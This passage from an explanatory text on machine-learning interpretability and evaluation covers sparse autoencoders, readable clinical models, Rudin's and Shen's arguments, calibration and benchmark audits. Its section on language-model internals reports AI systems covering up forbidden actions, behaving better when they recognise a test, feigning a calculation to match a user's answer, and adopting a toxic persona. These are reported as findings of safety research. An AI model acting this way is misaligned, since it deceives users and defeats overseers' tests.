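With *L* = 1, *δ* = 0.05 and *ε* = 0.01, five trials are enough for a 92 percent chance. The number of trials needed grows very quickly when features change together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten features. The hospital's question is much easier to answer, because a data scientist can switch the ward code from "ordinary" to "intensive care" for all 6,000 test patients and see how much the predictions change.

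### Internal features of language models

Large language models take in text, and a ranking of the words in a prompt often reveals little about how the model reached its answer. Researchers have therefore extended the idea to what happens inside the network. As it processes each word, the network produces long lists of numbers called activations, and a single number usually plays a part in many unrelated ideas. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few patterns chosen from a large dictionary. Its training minimises:

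(difference between the original activations and the rebuilt ones)² + *λ* × (total strength of the patterns used)

The second term forces it to use few patterns at a time, which tends to make each one easier to recognise. Researchers also call these patterns features, but unlike the columns in the hospital's table, these *internal features* are learned during training. People or other models infer what each one represents from the texts that activate it.

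In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traced how internal features affect one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced parts of the network with a substitute built from these features and calculated how much each active feature contributed to later ones and to the answer. They drew the results as an *attribution graph*, a diagram of features joined by arrows, and tested it by suppressing features in the original model. When a prompt described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, the graph included features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never named. Suppressing those features changed which symptom the model suggested asking about next.

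Another graph revealed the model doing something close to leakage. A user asked it to check a difficult calculation and mentioned that their own answer was 4. The model wrote out what looked like a calculation, but the graph showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer to find a middle step that would fit.

Such graphs are still partial, and the substitute leaves some of the network's behaviour unexplained. The researchers said they gained satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even a short prompt could take hours to analyse.

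Anthropic has examined models' internal features as part of its checks before release. In 2025 its researchers compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 at different points in training and found that features for fake or suspicious situations had become stronger. When they suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, it misbehaved more often in some of the tests, so part of its good behaviour may have depended on noticing that it was being tested. Before the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, they found that features related to concealment were active in episodes where early versions had covered up forbidden actions.

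Other companies have had mixed results. In 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that training GPT-4o on bad advice in one area made it behave badly in others, and that a "toxic persona" feature became active when this happened. A little more training on good examples reversed the change. A team at Google DeepMind, however, found that sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful requests than *probes*, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the activations. The team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, and Google has since put probes into Gemini to detect misuse. But people have to train a probe on examples of a problem, so it can detect only the kinds of problems they have already thought to look for.

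## The case for models that people can read and edit

Some researchers would not use a black box at all when a prediction can affect someone's health or freedom. The best-known argument for this is computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Many explanations of a black box are simpler models that imitate it. The imitation must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect one would make the original unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and users can't tell which cases those are.

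An explanation can predict a model's output well and still be wrong about how the model works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that includes race can partly reproduce scores based on other features.

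People are also more likely to make mistakes when they use complicated models. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks mistype 1 percent of them, about 73 percent of people will have at least one error in their record. The score also doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, and a judge who can't see the calculation may not realise this.

The claim that explanations must be wrong applies best to methods such as LIME, which build an imitation of the model. Exact Shapley values describe the real model, but they leave out most of its behaviour because they reduce it to one number per feature. In a readable model, the calculation itself is the explanation.

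Rudin suggests that for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid black-box models wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker rule would make companies report how accurate a readable model is on the same task. Companies have little reason to use readable models or report their accuracy voluntarily, because it is hard to charge for a simple formula.

### What it means to read a model

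Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complains that researchers call models interpretable without defining the word, and separates three kinds of transparency:

- *Simulatability*: a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time.
- *Decomposability*: each input, number and step has a meaning that a person can grasp, even if there are too many to hold in mind at once.
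- *Algorithmic transparency*: people understand the training method, for instance because they can prove that it always reaches the same solution.

A doctor mainly needs the first two. Even a decomposable model needs careful reading, because the meaning of each part depends on the others. In Lipton's example of a model that predicts flu, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity, which are reasons people get vaccinated.

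### Points, trees and curves

A *scoring system* is simple enough to calculate by hand. Rudin shows one that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. A person gets one point for having at least two prior arrests, another for at least five, one for a prior arrest under a local ordinance, and one for being 18 to 24 at release. Being 40 or older subtracts a point. A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none under a local ordinance, scores 2, which corresponds to a risk of 73.1 percent in the accompanying table.

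A program called RiskSLIM chose those features and points by making this total as small as possible:

average over people of log(1 + exp(−*y* × *s*)) + *λ* × (number of features that get points)

Here *y* is 1 for someone who was arrested and −1 for someone who was not, and *s* is the person's points plus a fixed starting value. The first part penalises wrong predictions, especially confident ones. The second penalises longer lists, and a person sets *λ* to decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter one. The points must be whole numbers from −10 to 10, which makes the best combination hard to find. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build a scoring system by hand before using the program.

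A *decision tree* asks a series of questions, such as whether the patient is over 80 and then whether they take more than 30 breaths a minute, until it reaches an answer. The usual method picks the question that helps most at each step and never reconsiders, which can produce far more questions than necessary. Newer programs look for the best tree as a whole by minimising:

(share of training cases the tree gets wrong) + *λ* × (number of end points)

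If *λ* is 0.01, the tree gets another end point only if that lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. A similar program produced Rudin's three-rule alternative to COMPAS. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On records from Broward County, Florida, their error rates were similar to those of COMPAS.

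A *generalised additive model* gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. For a patient with features *x*₁ to *xₙ* and a probability of death *p*:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *β* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *fₙ*(*xₙ*)

The left side is the *log-odds*, which is 0 when *p* is 50 percent and about −2.2 when *p* is 10 percent. The baseline *β* is the same for everyone. Each *f* is a curve that anyone can plot. If the curve for age has a value of 0.35 at age 86, then age adds 0.35 to an 86-year-old patient's log-odds, whatever the other features are.

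The most widely used version is the *explainable boosting machine*, which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues released as free software in *InterpretML* (2019). Training starts with flat curves. The program compares its predictions with the labels and fits a very small decision tree to the errors, using only the first feature. It adds a small fraction of that tree, such as a hundredth, to the first curve. Then it recalculates the errors and repeats the process for each of the other features in turn, for up to thousands of rounds. Cycling through the features in small steps prevents whichever comes first from getting all the credit that it shares with a correlated one. At the end, the program adds up each feature's trees into a stepped curve, which works as a lookup table. It can also add a few terms for pairs of features, which people can view as heat maps.

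### The pneumonia study

The asthma rule came from a 1990s project that compared ways of predicting deaths from pneumonia. Caruana and colleagues recall that neural networks did best, as measured by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived. On one dataset, the neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, an additive model with straight lines instead of curves. A program that learned rules was less accurate but revealed the asthma pattern.

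The researchers assumed the neural networks had learned the pattern too. They knew several ways to remove it, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received extra care and so appeared to be at low risk. The team decided the networks were too dangerous to use on patients and chose logistic regression, where anyone could see the weight for asthma and change it.

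Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained additive models on another of the project's datasets, in which 10.9 percent of the patients had died. They also tried to predict which patients at a large hospital would be readmitted within 30 days.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest (black box) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
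| Boosted trees (black box) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The additive model with pairs did slightly better than the black boxes on pneumonia and about as well as the best one on readmission. The table does not include a neural network, but in the 1990s neural networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on this pneumonia dataset. The additive model achieved most of that gain.

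The readable model's curves again showed a lower risk for patients with asthma, and also for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Nobody had noticed the last two patterns in the 1990s, because the rule-learning program had not produced rules about them. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says the old neural network had probably learned the chest-pain pattern too. These two patterns are better evidence for readable models than the asthma pattern, which the team already knew to look for. However, the researchers only suspected that faster treatment caused the lower risk, and they recommended further investigation.

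Other curves revealed problems with the records. The heart rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, the range that includes most healthy people. The researchers found that the records showed no patients in that range because staff had entered normal heart rates as zero. The age curve jumped at 67 and again at 86. The first jump might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, and the second might mean that doctors treat the very old differently, but either could be an accident of the data.

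### Repairing the asthma curve

Suppose the invented hospital group trains an additive model with 46 curves and ten pairwise terms. At five minutes each, the physician could read all 56 in under five hours. The temperature curve would have one section around 38 and another around 100, and the ward code would have a very large effect. The physician would also see that the asthma term subtracts 0.45 from the log-odds of patients with asthma and adds 0.05 to everyone else's.

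For one patient with asthma, the baseline and the other terms add up to −2.0. The asthma term lowers the total to −2.45, which is a predicted risk of 7.9 percent. If the hospitals admit patients whose risk is above 10 percent, they send this patient home. When the physician sets the asthma term to zero, the predicted risk rises to 11.9 percent and the patient is admitted.

Zero is probably still too low for a patient with asthma who gets no special treatment. If the right value were 0.6, this patient's risk would be 19.8 percent. The records can't supply the right value, because most patients with asthma did get special treatment. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, notes that collecting the correct data would be unethical because it would mean withholding care. The physician has to estimate the value from medical knowledge or leave it at zero.

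To edit the model properly, the physician has to know that patients with asthma did well because they received intensive care and, according to Caruana, tend to seek help sooner. The physician must then ask whether they will still get that care once the model is in use. If every patient with asthma went to intensive care whatever the model predicted, the original curve would give the right risk and the edit would make it wrong. Caruana (2022) argues in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the unedited model suits insurers, who want to know how many patients will die under normal care, but that it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments.

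The physician should also check for other terms that carry the same effect. Wheezing is common in asthma, so its curve may also be too low, and any pairwise term that includes asthma needs the same correction. Deleting the asthma column and retraining could make this worse, because the model might shift more of the effect onto wheezing. Editing the finished model leaves the other curves unchanged.

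### Editing tools and monotonic constraints

Changing a curve in an additive model used to require programming. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a tool that lets doctors and data scientists edit these models on screen. The user selects part of a curve and can flatten, raise or smooth it, or delete its effect. The tool immediately shows how accuracy changes, both overall and for the patients affected, and which groups those patients mostly belong to. It logs every edit, with space for a reason, and lets the user undo any of them.

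The researchers used it with a physician to repair the pneumonia model from 2015. They set the asthma term to zero, which they called a conservative edit. The model also scored patients over 100 as if they were about 30 years younger. This could be chance, since there were few such patients, or people who live that long may be unusually robust. The physician did not want to deny them care on such weak evidence, so the team raised their risk to match that of slightly younger patients. This change affected 28 of the 5,000 patients in the sample, and the edited model wrongly flagged two more survivors as likely to die. The tool also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women.

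People can also require a curve to be *monotonic*, meaning that it only rises or only falls. GAM Changer does this with a method called isotonic regression. It divides the selected part of the curve into intervals and replaces each old score with a new one, making this total as small as possible:

sum over intervals of (patients in the interval) × (new score − old score)²

No new score may be lower than the one before it. Suppose 40 patients in their late nineties have a score of 0.50, and 10 patients over 100 have a score of 0.20. The method gives both groups their weighted average, 0.44. This removes the dip but slightly lowers the score for the 40 younger patients, so a cautious doctor might instead raise the older group's score to 0.50 by hand.

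Many training programs can impose the same monotonicity constraint on a black-box model while it learns. This is an easy way to add medical knowledge, but it can do harm if someone applies it to the wrong feature. For example, very low and very high body temperatures are both dangerous, so a curve for temperature should not be monotonic over its whole range.

There is still little evidence that editing helps. Wang, Kale and colleagues had seven data scientists try the tool on a loan model, and all seven gave it the top rating for enjoyment. The participants were volunteers who already used additive models, and the study did not measure whether their edits improved decisions about real borrowers.

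### Choosing among equally good models

Instead of editing one model, people can choose from many. The *Rashomon set*, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event, contains every model whose error is within a small margin *ε* of the best:

error of the model ≤ error of the best model + *ε*

Rudin uses this to argue that accurate, readable models should often exist. With limited data, many different models are often about equally accurate, and such a large, varied set probably includes a simple one. This is likely rather than guaranteed, and it depends on the data. If a black box is much more accurate than every other model, no readable model will match it.

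In 2022 Rui Xin and colleagues, including Rudin, published TreeFARMS, a program that lists every short decision tree in the set. The physician could discard the trees that use the ward code or treat asthma as protective, and pick one that makes medical sense. The physician can't choose by test score because the trees are all about equally accurate. But two of them may give different predictions for the same patient, so someone should be able to explain why the hospitals chose one over the other.

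### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for tables whose columns have clear meanings. In a project on electrical faults in New York City, the methods Rudin's team tried differed in accuracy by at most 1 percent. The team gained more by reading the models, finding mistakes in the data and training again. In an early test of the explainable boosting machine, Nori and colleagues compared it with four other methods, using default settings, on five datasets. It had the best or tied for the best AUC on four of them.

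Later comparisons cover many more datasets. For *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) checked 1,053 datasets by hand and kept 51 that represent realistic prediction tasks. They score models by AUC on tasks with two possible answers and by other error measures on the rest. Each model then gets a chess-style Elo rating based on how often it beats the others. A model with a 400-point lead over another is expected to beat it on 91 percent of datasets.

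The table shows some of the results from late October 2026 that Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) reported in *TabAbax*. The last column is the average percentage by which the best method on each dataset reduced the error.

| Method | Elo | Expected to beat the explainable boosting machine | Possible reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained black box) | 1,957 | 98% | 4.4% |
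| CatBoost (boosted trees, black box) | 1,400 | 70% | 16.7% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,254 | n/a | 20.6% |
| Random forest (black box) | 1,173 | 39% | 22.7% |
| Linear model | 988 | 18% | 33.8% |

The readable model still beats random forests and comes fairly close to boosted trees. If the best method's error on some task were 0.100, these averages would correspond to about 0.105 for Kumo-Tabular, 0.120 for CatBoost and 0.126 for the explainable boosting machine. The rating of 1,254 is for a blend of several explainable boosting machines, which is harder to read than one. The best single configuration scored 1,220.

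Most of the gap comes from *pretrained tabular models*, a type that barely existed when Rudin wrote. Their developers train a large neural network on huge numbers of tables, many of them artificial. A hospital, for example, can give the network its past records along with a new patient's, and the network predicts the outcome without further training. This produces no formula for the hospital's data that anyone could read or edit. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) shows such models still at the top of TabArena in November. They also do well in lending, where Rudin cited a 2018 competition in which readable models matched black boxes. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), the pretrained model TabPFN-3 had a higher average AUC than CatBoost on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets.

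So readable models are now less accurate than black boxes on average, though the gap varies between datasets. A rule against black boxes wherever a readable model is equally accurate would therefore apply less often than it would have in 2018. The hospital group would need to test both kinds of model on its own records to find out how much accuracy it would lose with a readable one.

The type of readable model often matters less. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared readable methods on 216 datasets but included no black boxes. Explainable boosting machines came first, but on the 79 datasets with two possible answers, their lead was slight and most of the other methods were hard to rank. Decision trees from a program that searches for the best short tree were much smaller than ordinary ones and nearly as accurate, but took about a hundred times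 as long to train.

All these scores measure how closely a model's predictions match the recorded outcomes. In the hospital data, a black box scores higher for learning that asthma is protective, and a physician who corrects that pattern in a model lowers its score. A small lead on the test set could therefore come partly from patterns that a doctor would want to remove.

### Images and text

A single pixel or word means little, so a curve for each one would explain little. One alternative for images is a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures and adds up the similarities to reach its answer. Rudin describes one that identifies a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known examples. Such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary ones they came from. But a neural network still calculates the similarities,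 so a person can see which parts matched without knowing why.

*Concept bottleneck models*, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, first predict concepts that people have named and then use only those concepts to predict the answer. For a knee X-ray, the concepts include bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint. If the model misses a bone spur, a doctor can correct that concept, and the model updates its final prediction. These models were as accurate as ordinary networks on knee X-rays, but on photographs of birds they got about 20 to 24 percent wrong, compared with about 17 percent for an ordinary network. People also have to label the concepts in the training data, and later studies found that the numbers for each concept can carry extra information unrelated to that concept.

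The trade-offs are larger for readable language models. In 2023 John Hewitt and colleagues built a language model called a Backpack, which stores several meanings for each word and predicts the next word from a weighted sum of them. They reduced gender bias by lowering the weight of one stored meaning of words such as "nurse". The model needed 170 million parameters (adjustable numbers) to match an ordinary one with 124 million, and people still couldn't interpret the part that sets the weights.

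In 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models with nearly all connections set to zero. This let them trace how a model completes simple pieces of computer code. To close a quotation, for example, the model detects whether the opening mark was single or double and copies the same kind to the end. These models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of similar ability, and the researchers had trouble making them larger while keeping them readable. They are useful for studying how language models work, but they are far from replacing the ones people use.

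### Models too large to follow, and wrong edits

Even a model made of readable parts can be too big to read. Lipton points out that a very long list of rules or a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. The readmission model by Caruana and colleagues had 4,456 terms, and a physician who spent five minutes on each would need about 370 hours. Instead, the researchers looked at the terms that mattered most for one patient at a time. For one high-risk patient, these were six drugs, mostly for cancer and its side effects. This shows exactly how much each term contributes to the prediction, whereas a model that imitates a black box gives only an approximation. But a fault in a rarely used term could go unnoticed until it affects someone. People may also miss errors in small models, since one experiment found that clear models did not help people catch errors.

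People can also edit a model wrongly. In the study by Wang, Kale and colleagues, the loan model gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt. Five of the seven data scientists thought this made sense, because such people have little experience of repaying loans. Two of those five raised the scores anyway, one to make the curve monotonic and the other to avoid punishing people for having no debt. Another would not change them without asking a finance expert. One participant worried that anyone could add "whatever relationship they want" instead of letting the model learn from the data.

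Test scores are a poor safeguard against this, because good and bad edits can both lower them. GAM Changer makes users confirm every edit before saving the model, and it keeps a log so that others can challenge the reasons for the edits. But its developers acknowledge that it cannot stop someone from adding a harmful bias. If the physician changes the asthma curve, a second doctor should check the reasoning.

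## The case for judging a system by tests of its behaviour

Shen (2022) argues in *Trust in AI* that people can judge a system by what it does. For example, doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and patients with a new pacemaker check their own pulse until they learn to trust the device. On this view, physicians should spend less time reading curves and more time designing tests, because a model can look sensible and still be wrong.

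The paper's full title claims that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while *black-box interaction* is both. Black-box interaction means running a model on any input, as often as one likes, without seeing inside it.

### Shen's argument

Shen treats an AI system as a function, which gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. (If a model uses random numbers, they count as part of the input.) A function has no intentions, so the only thing to ask about is its behaviour. Like Jacovi and colleagues, Shen holds that people trust a system to fulfil a particular contract. A contract specifies the data the system will face, the tasks that measure its behaviour, and a rule for deciding whether the results count as success. Trustworthiness is then a probability:

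P(the system meets the contract | the evidence about its behaviour)

Shen uses the term *behaviour certificate* for a piece of evidence together with the conclusion it supports. For example, if a model catches 90 percent of deaths in records it was not trained on, it should catch about 90 percent in similar records. Looking inside a model can also produce certificates. If this shows that a model recognises photographs of chocolate sauce by the spoons in them, the model will probably miss chocolate sauce without a spoon.

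The paper then ranks people's access to a model. At level 0, they don't know the model exists. At level 1, they know about it but can run it only in a limited way. At level 2, they can run it at will, and at level 3 they can also see inside it. Checking a contract doesn't require level 3, because it only requires measuring properties of the model on data, and someone at level 2 can measure any property on any data.

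To support the other half of the claim, Shen imagines someone who can read a model but not run it. Programmers may trust a very short program after reading it, but they test long ones, and drugs need trials however good the theory behind them. The only way to find out what some programs do is to run them.

### Testing the premises

The first half of the argument follows from the definitions, but "sufficient" here means only that tests could reveal any fault in the model's behaviour if someone chose the right ones. Even if all 46 features in the hospital data were yes-or-no answers, there would be about 70 trillion possible patients to test. Shen concedes that level 2 access is sufficient "in principle" and that using it may take enormous effort.

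Another premise is that people can express what they want as a task a computer can score. Shen admits this is difficult for ethical principles but thinks people should try. The asthma pattern raises a different difficulty, because the records can't show how asthmatic patients would do without special treatment. A data scientist can still change the asthma entry from "no" to "yes" for every test patient and see the predicted risks fall. But they must think of trying asthma, and recognising the result as a fault takes medical knowledge. With the readable model, the physician could find the pattern without suspecting it first.

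Shen accepts that reading a model takes little or no data and is especially good for discovering what the model will get wrong.

The claim that black-box interaction is *necessary* is weaker. The body of the paper limits it to "many real problems" and says that reading can be enough when the model and the contract are simple. Anyone who can follow a whole scoring system can also work out its predictions on paper, which is a way of running it. The argument is a good reason for the hospital group never to rely on reading alone, but a much weaker reason to think that testing alone would find all five faults.

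### Choosing a measure and a cut-off

Before a test begins, people decide which risks to measure and how to measure them. NIST advises developers to start with the most serious risks, record any they will not or cannot measure, and list the measures they considered but did not use. Without such a list, a developer could try ten measures and report only the one that makes the system look best.

Some properties are much easier to score than others. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) drew on 63 publications and found that fairness had the most developed criteria of the EU's seven requirements. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) says that evaluators can use established measures for technical properties such as robustness, while fairness and human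 control often call for ethical, legal and cultural judgment. Both can be right, because fairness has many formulas and choosing among them still takes judgment.

Suppose the hospital group corrects the temperatures and labels, removes the ward code and trains a new model. It then tests the model on 1,000 new patients, 120 of whom died. With a cut-off of 10 percent risk, the model flags 350 patients for admission, including 100 of those who died. With a cut-off of 5 percent, it flags 510, including 110 who died. The lower cut-off therefore flags ten more patients who died, but also 150 more who survived.

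If missing a death is *k* times as bad as an unnecessary admission, the hospitals should admit a patient whose probability of dying, *p*, satisfies:

*p* > 1 ÷ (1 + *k*)

A 10 percent cut-off therefore implies that a missed death is 9 times as bad as an unnecessary admission, and a 5 percent cut-off implies that it is 19 times as bad. Software can calculate the cut-off only after someone has chosen *k*, and patients might choose a higher *k* than the managers who pay for the beds. The formula also assumes that the predicted risks are accurate, so that about 10 percent of patients with a predicted risk of 10 percent would die.

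### Separating groups and checking calibration

At the 10 percent cut-off, the new model catches 83 percent of deaths overall, but it catches 90 percent in the larger group of patients (90 of 100) and only 50 percent in the smaller one (10 of 20). The physician had asked for extra test records from the smaller group so that there would be enough deaths to count.

With only twenty deaths, the true rate for the smaller group could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 70 percent, although even 70 is well below 90. Someone also has to decide which groups to compare. Software can split the results by age or sex, but it can't compare groups that nobody recorded, and if it tries hundreds of splits, some will show large gaps by chance.

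A model is *calibrated* if its predicted risks match what happens. Among patients to whom it gives a 20 percent risk, about 20 percent should die. To check this, an analyst sorts patients into bands by predicted risk and calculates:

calibration error = sum over bands of (share of patients in the band) × |average predicted risk − share who died|

AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so it does not measure calibration. If a programming mistake halved every predicted risk, the AUC would stay the same, but far fewer patients would exceed the 10 percent cut-off.

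The averages for the 1,000 test patients show why groups matter here too:

| Group | Patients | Average predicted risk | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 800 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Smaller group | 200 | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 11.0% | 12.0% |

The overall figures look nearly right, but the model predicts only half the real risk for the smaller group. This probably explains many of the missed deaths. The team could adjust those predictions upwards, or find out why they are too low.

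A well-calibrated score can still mislead people if its label measures the wrong thing. The scores that Obermeyer and colleagues examined were well calibrated for medical costs but understated how ill Black patients were. Measures of fairness can also conflict. Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that when two groups have different rates of an outcome, an imperfect model can't have equal miss rates, equal false-alarm rates and equally reliable warnings in both. People have to decide which of these matters most.

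### Tests on patients from elsewhere

A good result on one hospital's patients is evidence that a model works for those patients. Shen says a common mistake in early medical AI was to conclude from such a result that the model would also work at another hospital.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used commercial program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Its developer had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured an AUC of 0.63. The program missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalised patients.

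The hospital group could have tested its original model in a similar way, by running it silently on newly arrived patients for a month and checking who died within 30 days. The ward codes would not exist yet when the model made its predictions, and the death count would include deaths at home. The score would probably fall sharply, and the group would have evidence of the leakage and the wrong labels without looking inside the model.

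The asthma pattern, however, would pass this test. Doctors would not see the predictions, so they would keep sending asthmatic patients to intensive care, and most of those patients would survive, as the model predicted. The danger appears only when doctors start to follow the model, and testing its behaviour at that point puts patients' lives at risk.

### Model cards and red-teaming

The people who will use the model need to see the test results. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the *model card*, a short document in which developers state what a model is for, how they tested it and on what data, and how well it did for different groups. The hospital's card should include the 90 and 50 percent figures, the number of deaths behind each, the cut-off, and a warning that nobody knows how well the model predicts risk for asthmatic patients outside intensive care. Shen recommends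 writing such evidence in both technical and plain language, so that more people can judge it.

Developers usually write their own cards, which gives them a chance to leave out bad results. NIST recommends separate testing teams and assessors who did not build the system, along with advice from users and affected communities.

In *red-teaming*, people deliberately try to make a system fail. In 2022, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic published 38,961 such attacks on language models, written by paid crowd workers who tried to get harmful answers. The physician could test the risk model in a similar way, for example by inventing a 25-year-old with asthma and dangerously low oxygen and checking whether the model rates this patient as safe to send home.

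Looking for failures is an efficient use of a few hours, because one convincing failure can be enough to delay a release. Finding none in that time is much weaker evidence that the system is safe, because testers look for the faults they can imagine. A medical system's next patient may have a combination of symptoms that nobody tried.

### Measuring agreement between graders

Deaths are easy to count, but many tests need someone to judge whether an answer is good. Suppose two doctors review 200 of the model's recommendations and say whether each was reasonable:

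| | Second doctor: reasonable | Second doctor: unreasonable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor: reasonable | 125 | 15 | 140 |
| First doctor: unreasonable | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

They agree on 160 of the 200, or 80 percent. Some of this would happen even if they answered at random, because both say "reasonable" most of the time. The first doctor says it in 70 percent of cases and the second in 75 percent, so chance alone would make them agree in 0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 60 percent of cases. *Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

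*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 0.5

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The two doctors' kappa was halfway between, so the hospital group should probably clarify what "reasonable" means before relying on their grades.

Kappa can be low even when graders agree often, if nearly all the answers are the same. If each doctor called 95 percent of the recommendations reasonable and they agreed on 90 percent, chance agreement would be 90.5 percent and kappa would be slightly below zero. A high kappa does not prove that the graders are right, since two doctors with the same training may share a mistaken belief.

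### Correct programs that failed the test

Automatic tests avoid disagreements between graders, but people write the tests and can make mistakes in them. SWE-bench Verified was one of the main benchmarks for AI models that write code. A model receives a description of a real problem in one of 12 open-source projects and writes a change to fix it. The change succeeds if it passes automatic tests that the model can't see. To create this version of SWE-bench in 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems and kept 500.

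The careful selection did not keep out flawed problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent. In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description did not mention, so correct solutions without it failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for things the description had not requested. One description covered a single bug, but the tests covered three.

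The flawed problems make up about 82 of the full 500. If no program could pass them, even a perfect programmer would score only about 84 percent, and the best model had already reached 80.9 percent.

The benchmark had another fault: models had seen some of its problems or their official solutions during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning mentioned a detail from the software's release notes that the problem description did not require. OpenAI then probed three models from different companies, and each could reproduce parts of some problems or their official solutions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-Bench Pro.

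OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks, in which software flagged 286 as suspicious. A review that used AI agents, with a researcher making the final decisions, judged 200 of these broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark is faulty and no longer recommends it.

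The best models passed 80.3 percent of the tasks, so they must have passed some of the broken ones. This may be partly because some tests were lenient enough to accept incomplete solutions. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, compared with 4.1 percent in the AI-assisted review. The two reviews overlapped on the kind of fault in 74 percent of cases, a figure that is not corrected for chance.

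### Benchmarks based on professional judgment

Even a correct program may be unacceptable to the people who maintain it. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied code changes by AI agents from 2024 and 2025 that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The projects' maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, would have rejected about half, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because a human programmer could have revised the work after feedback.

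*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that is meant to measure whether a maintainer would accept a change into a project. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, each change is checked against hidden tests and a list of criteria written by maintainers. The criteria include whether the change works, whether it breaks anything else and whether it follows the project's conventions. Cognition, the company behind the benchmark, released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026, and Anthropic reported a score of 49.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 the following month. Cognition also sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in which qualities the benchmark rewards.

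The Remote Labor Index applies a similar standard to freelance work. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* lists 240 projects in 23 fields, totalling more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators compare each AI-made product with one that a paid professional produced. The score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent in November 2026.

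These scores are closer to what an employer wants to know than the share of automatic tests passed. But human judgment is slow and expensive, and evaluators may disagree about the quality of an animation or a building design. An overall score also gives little indication of how bad the failures are, since it may count an ugly logo that a client can send back the same as a hospital discharge that leads to a patient's death.

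### Whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests

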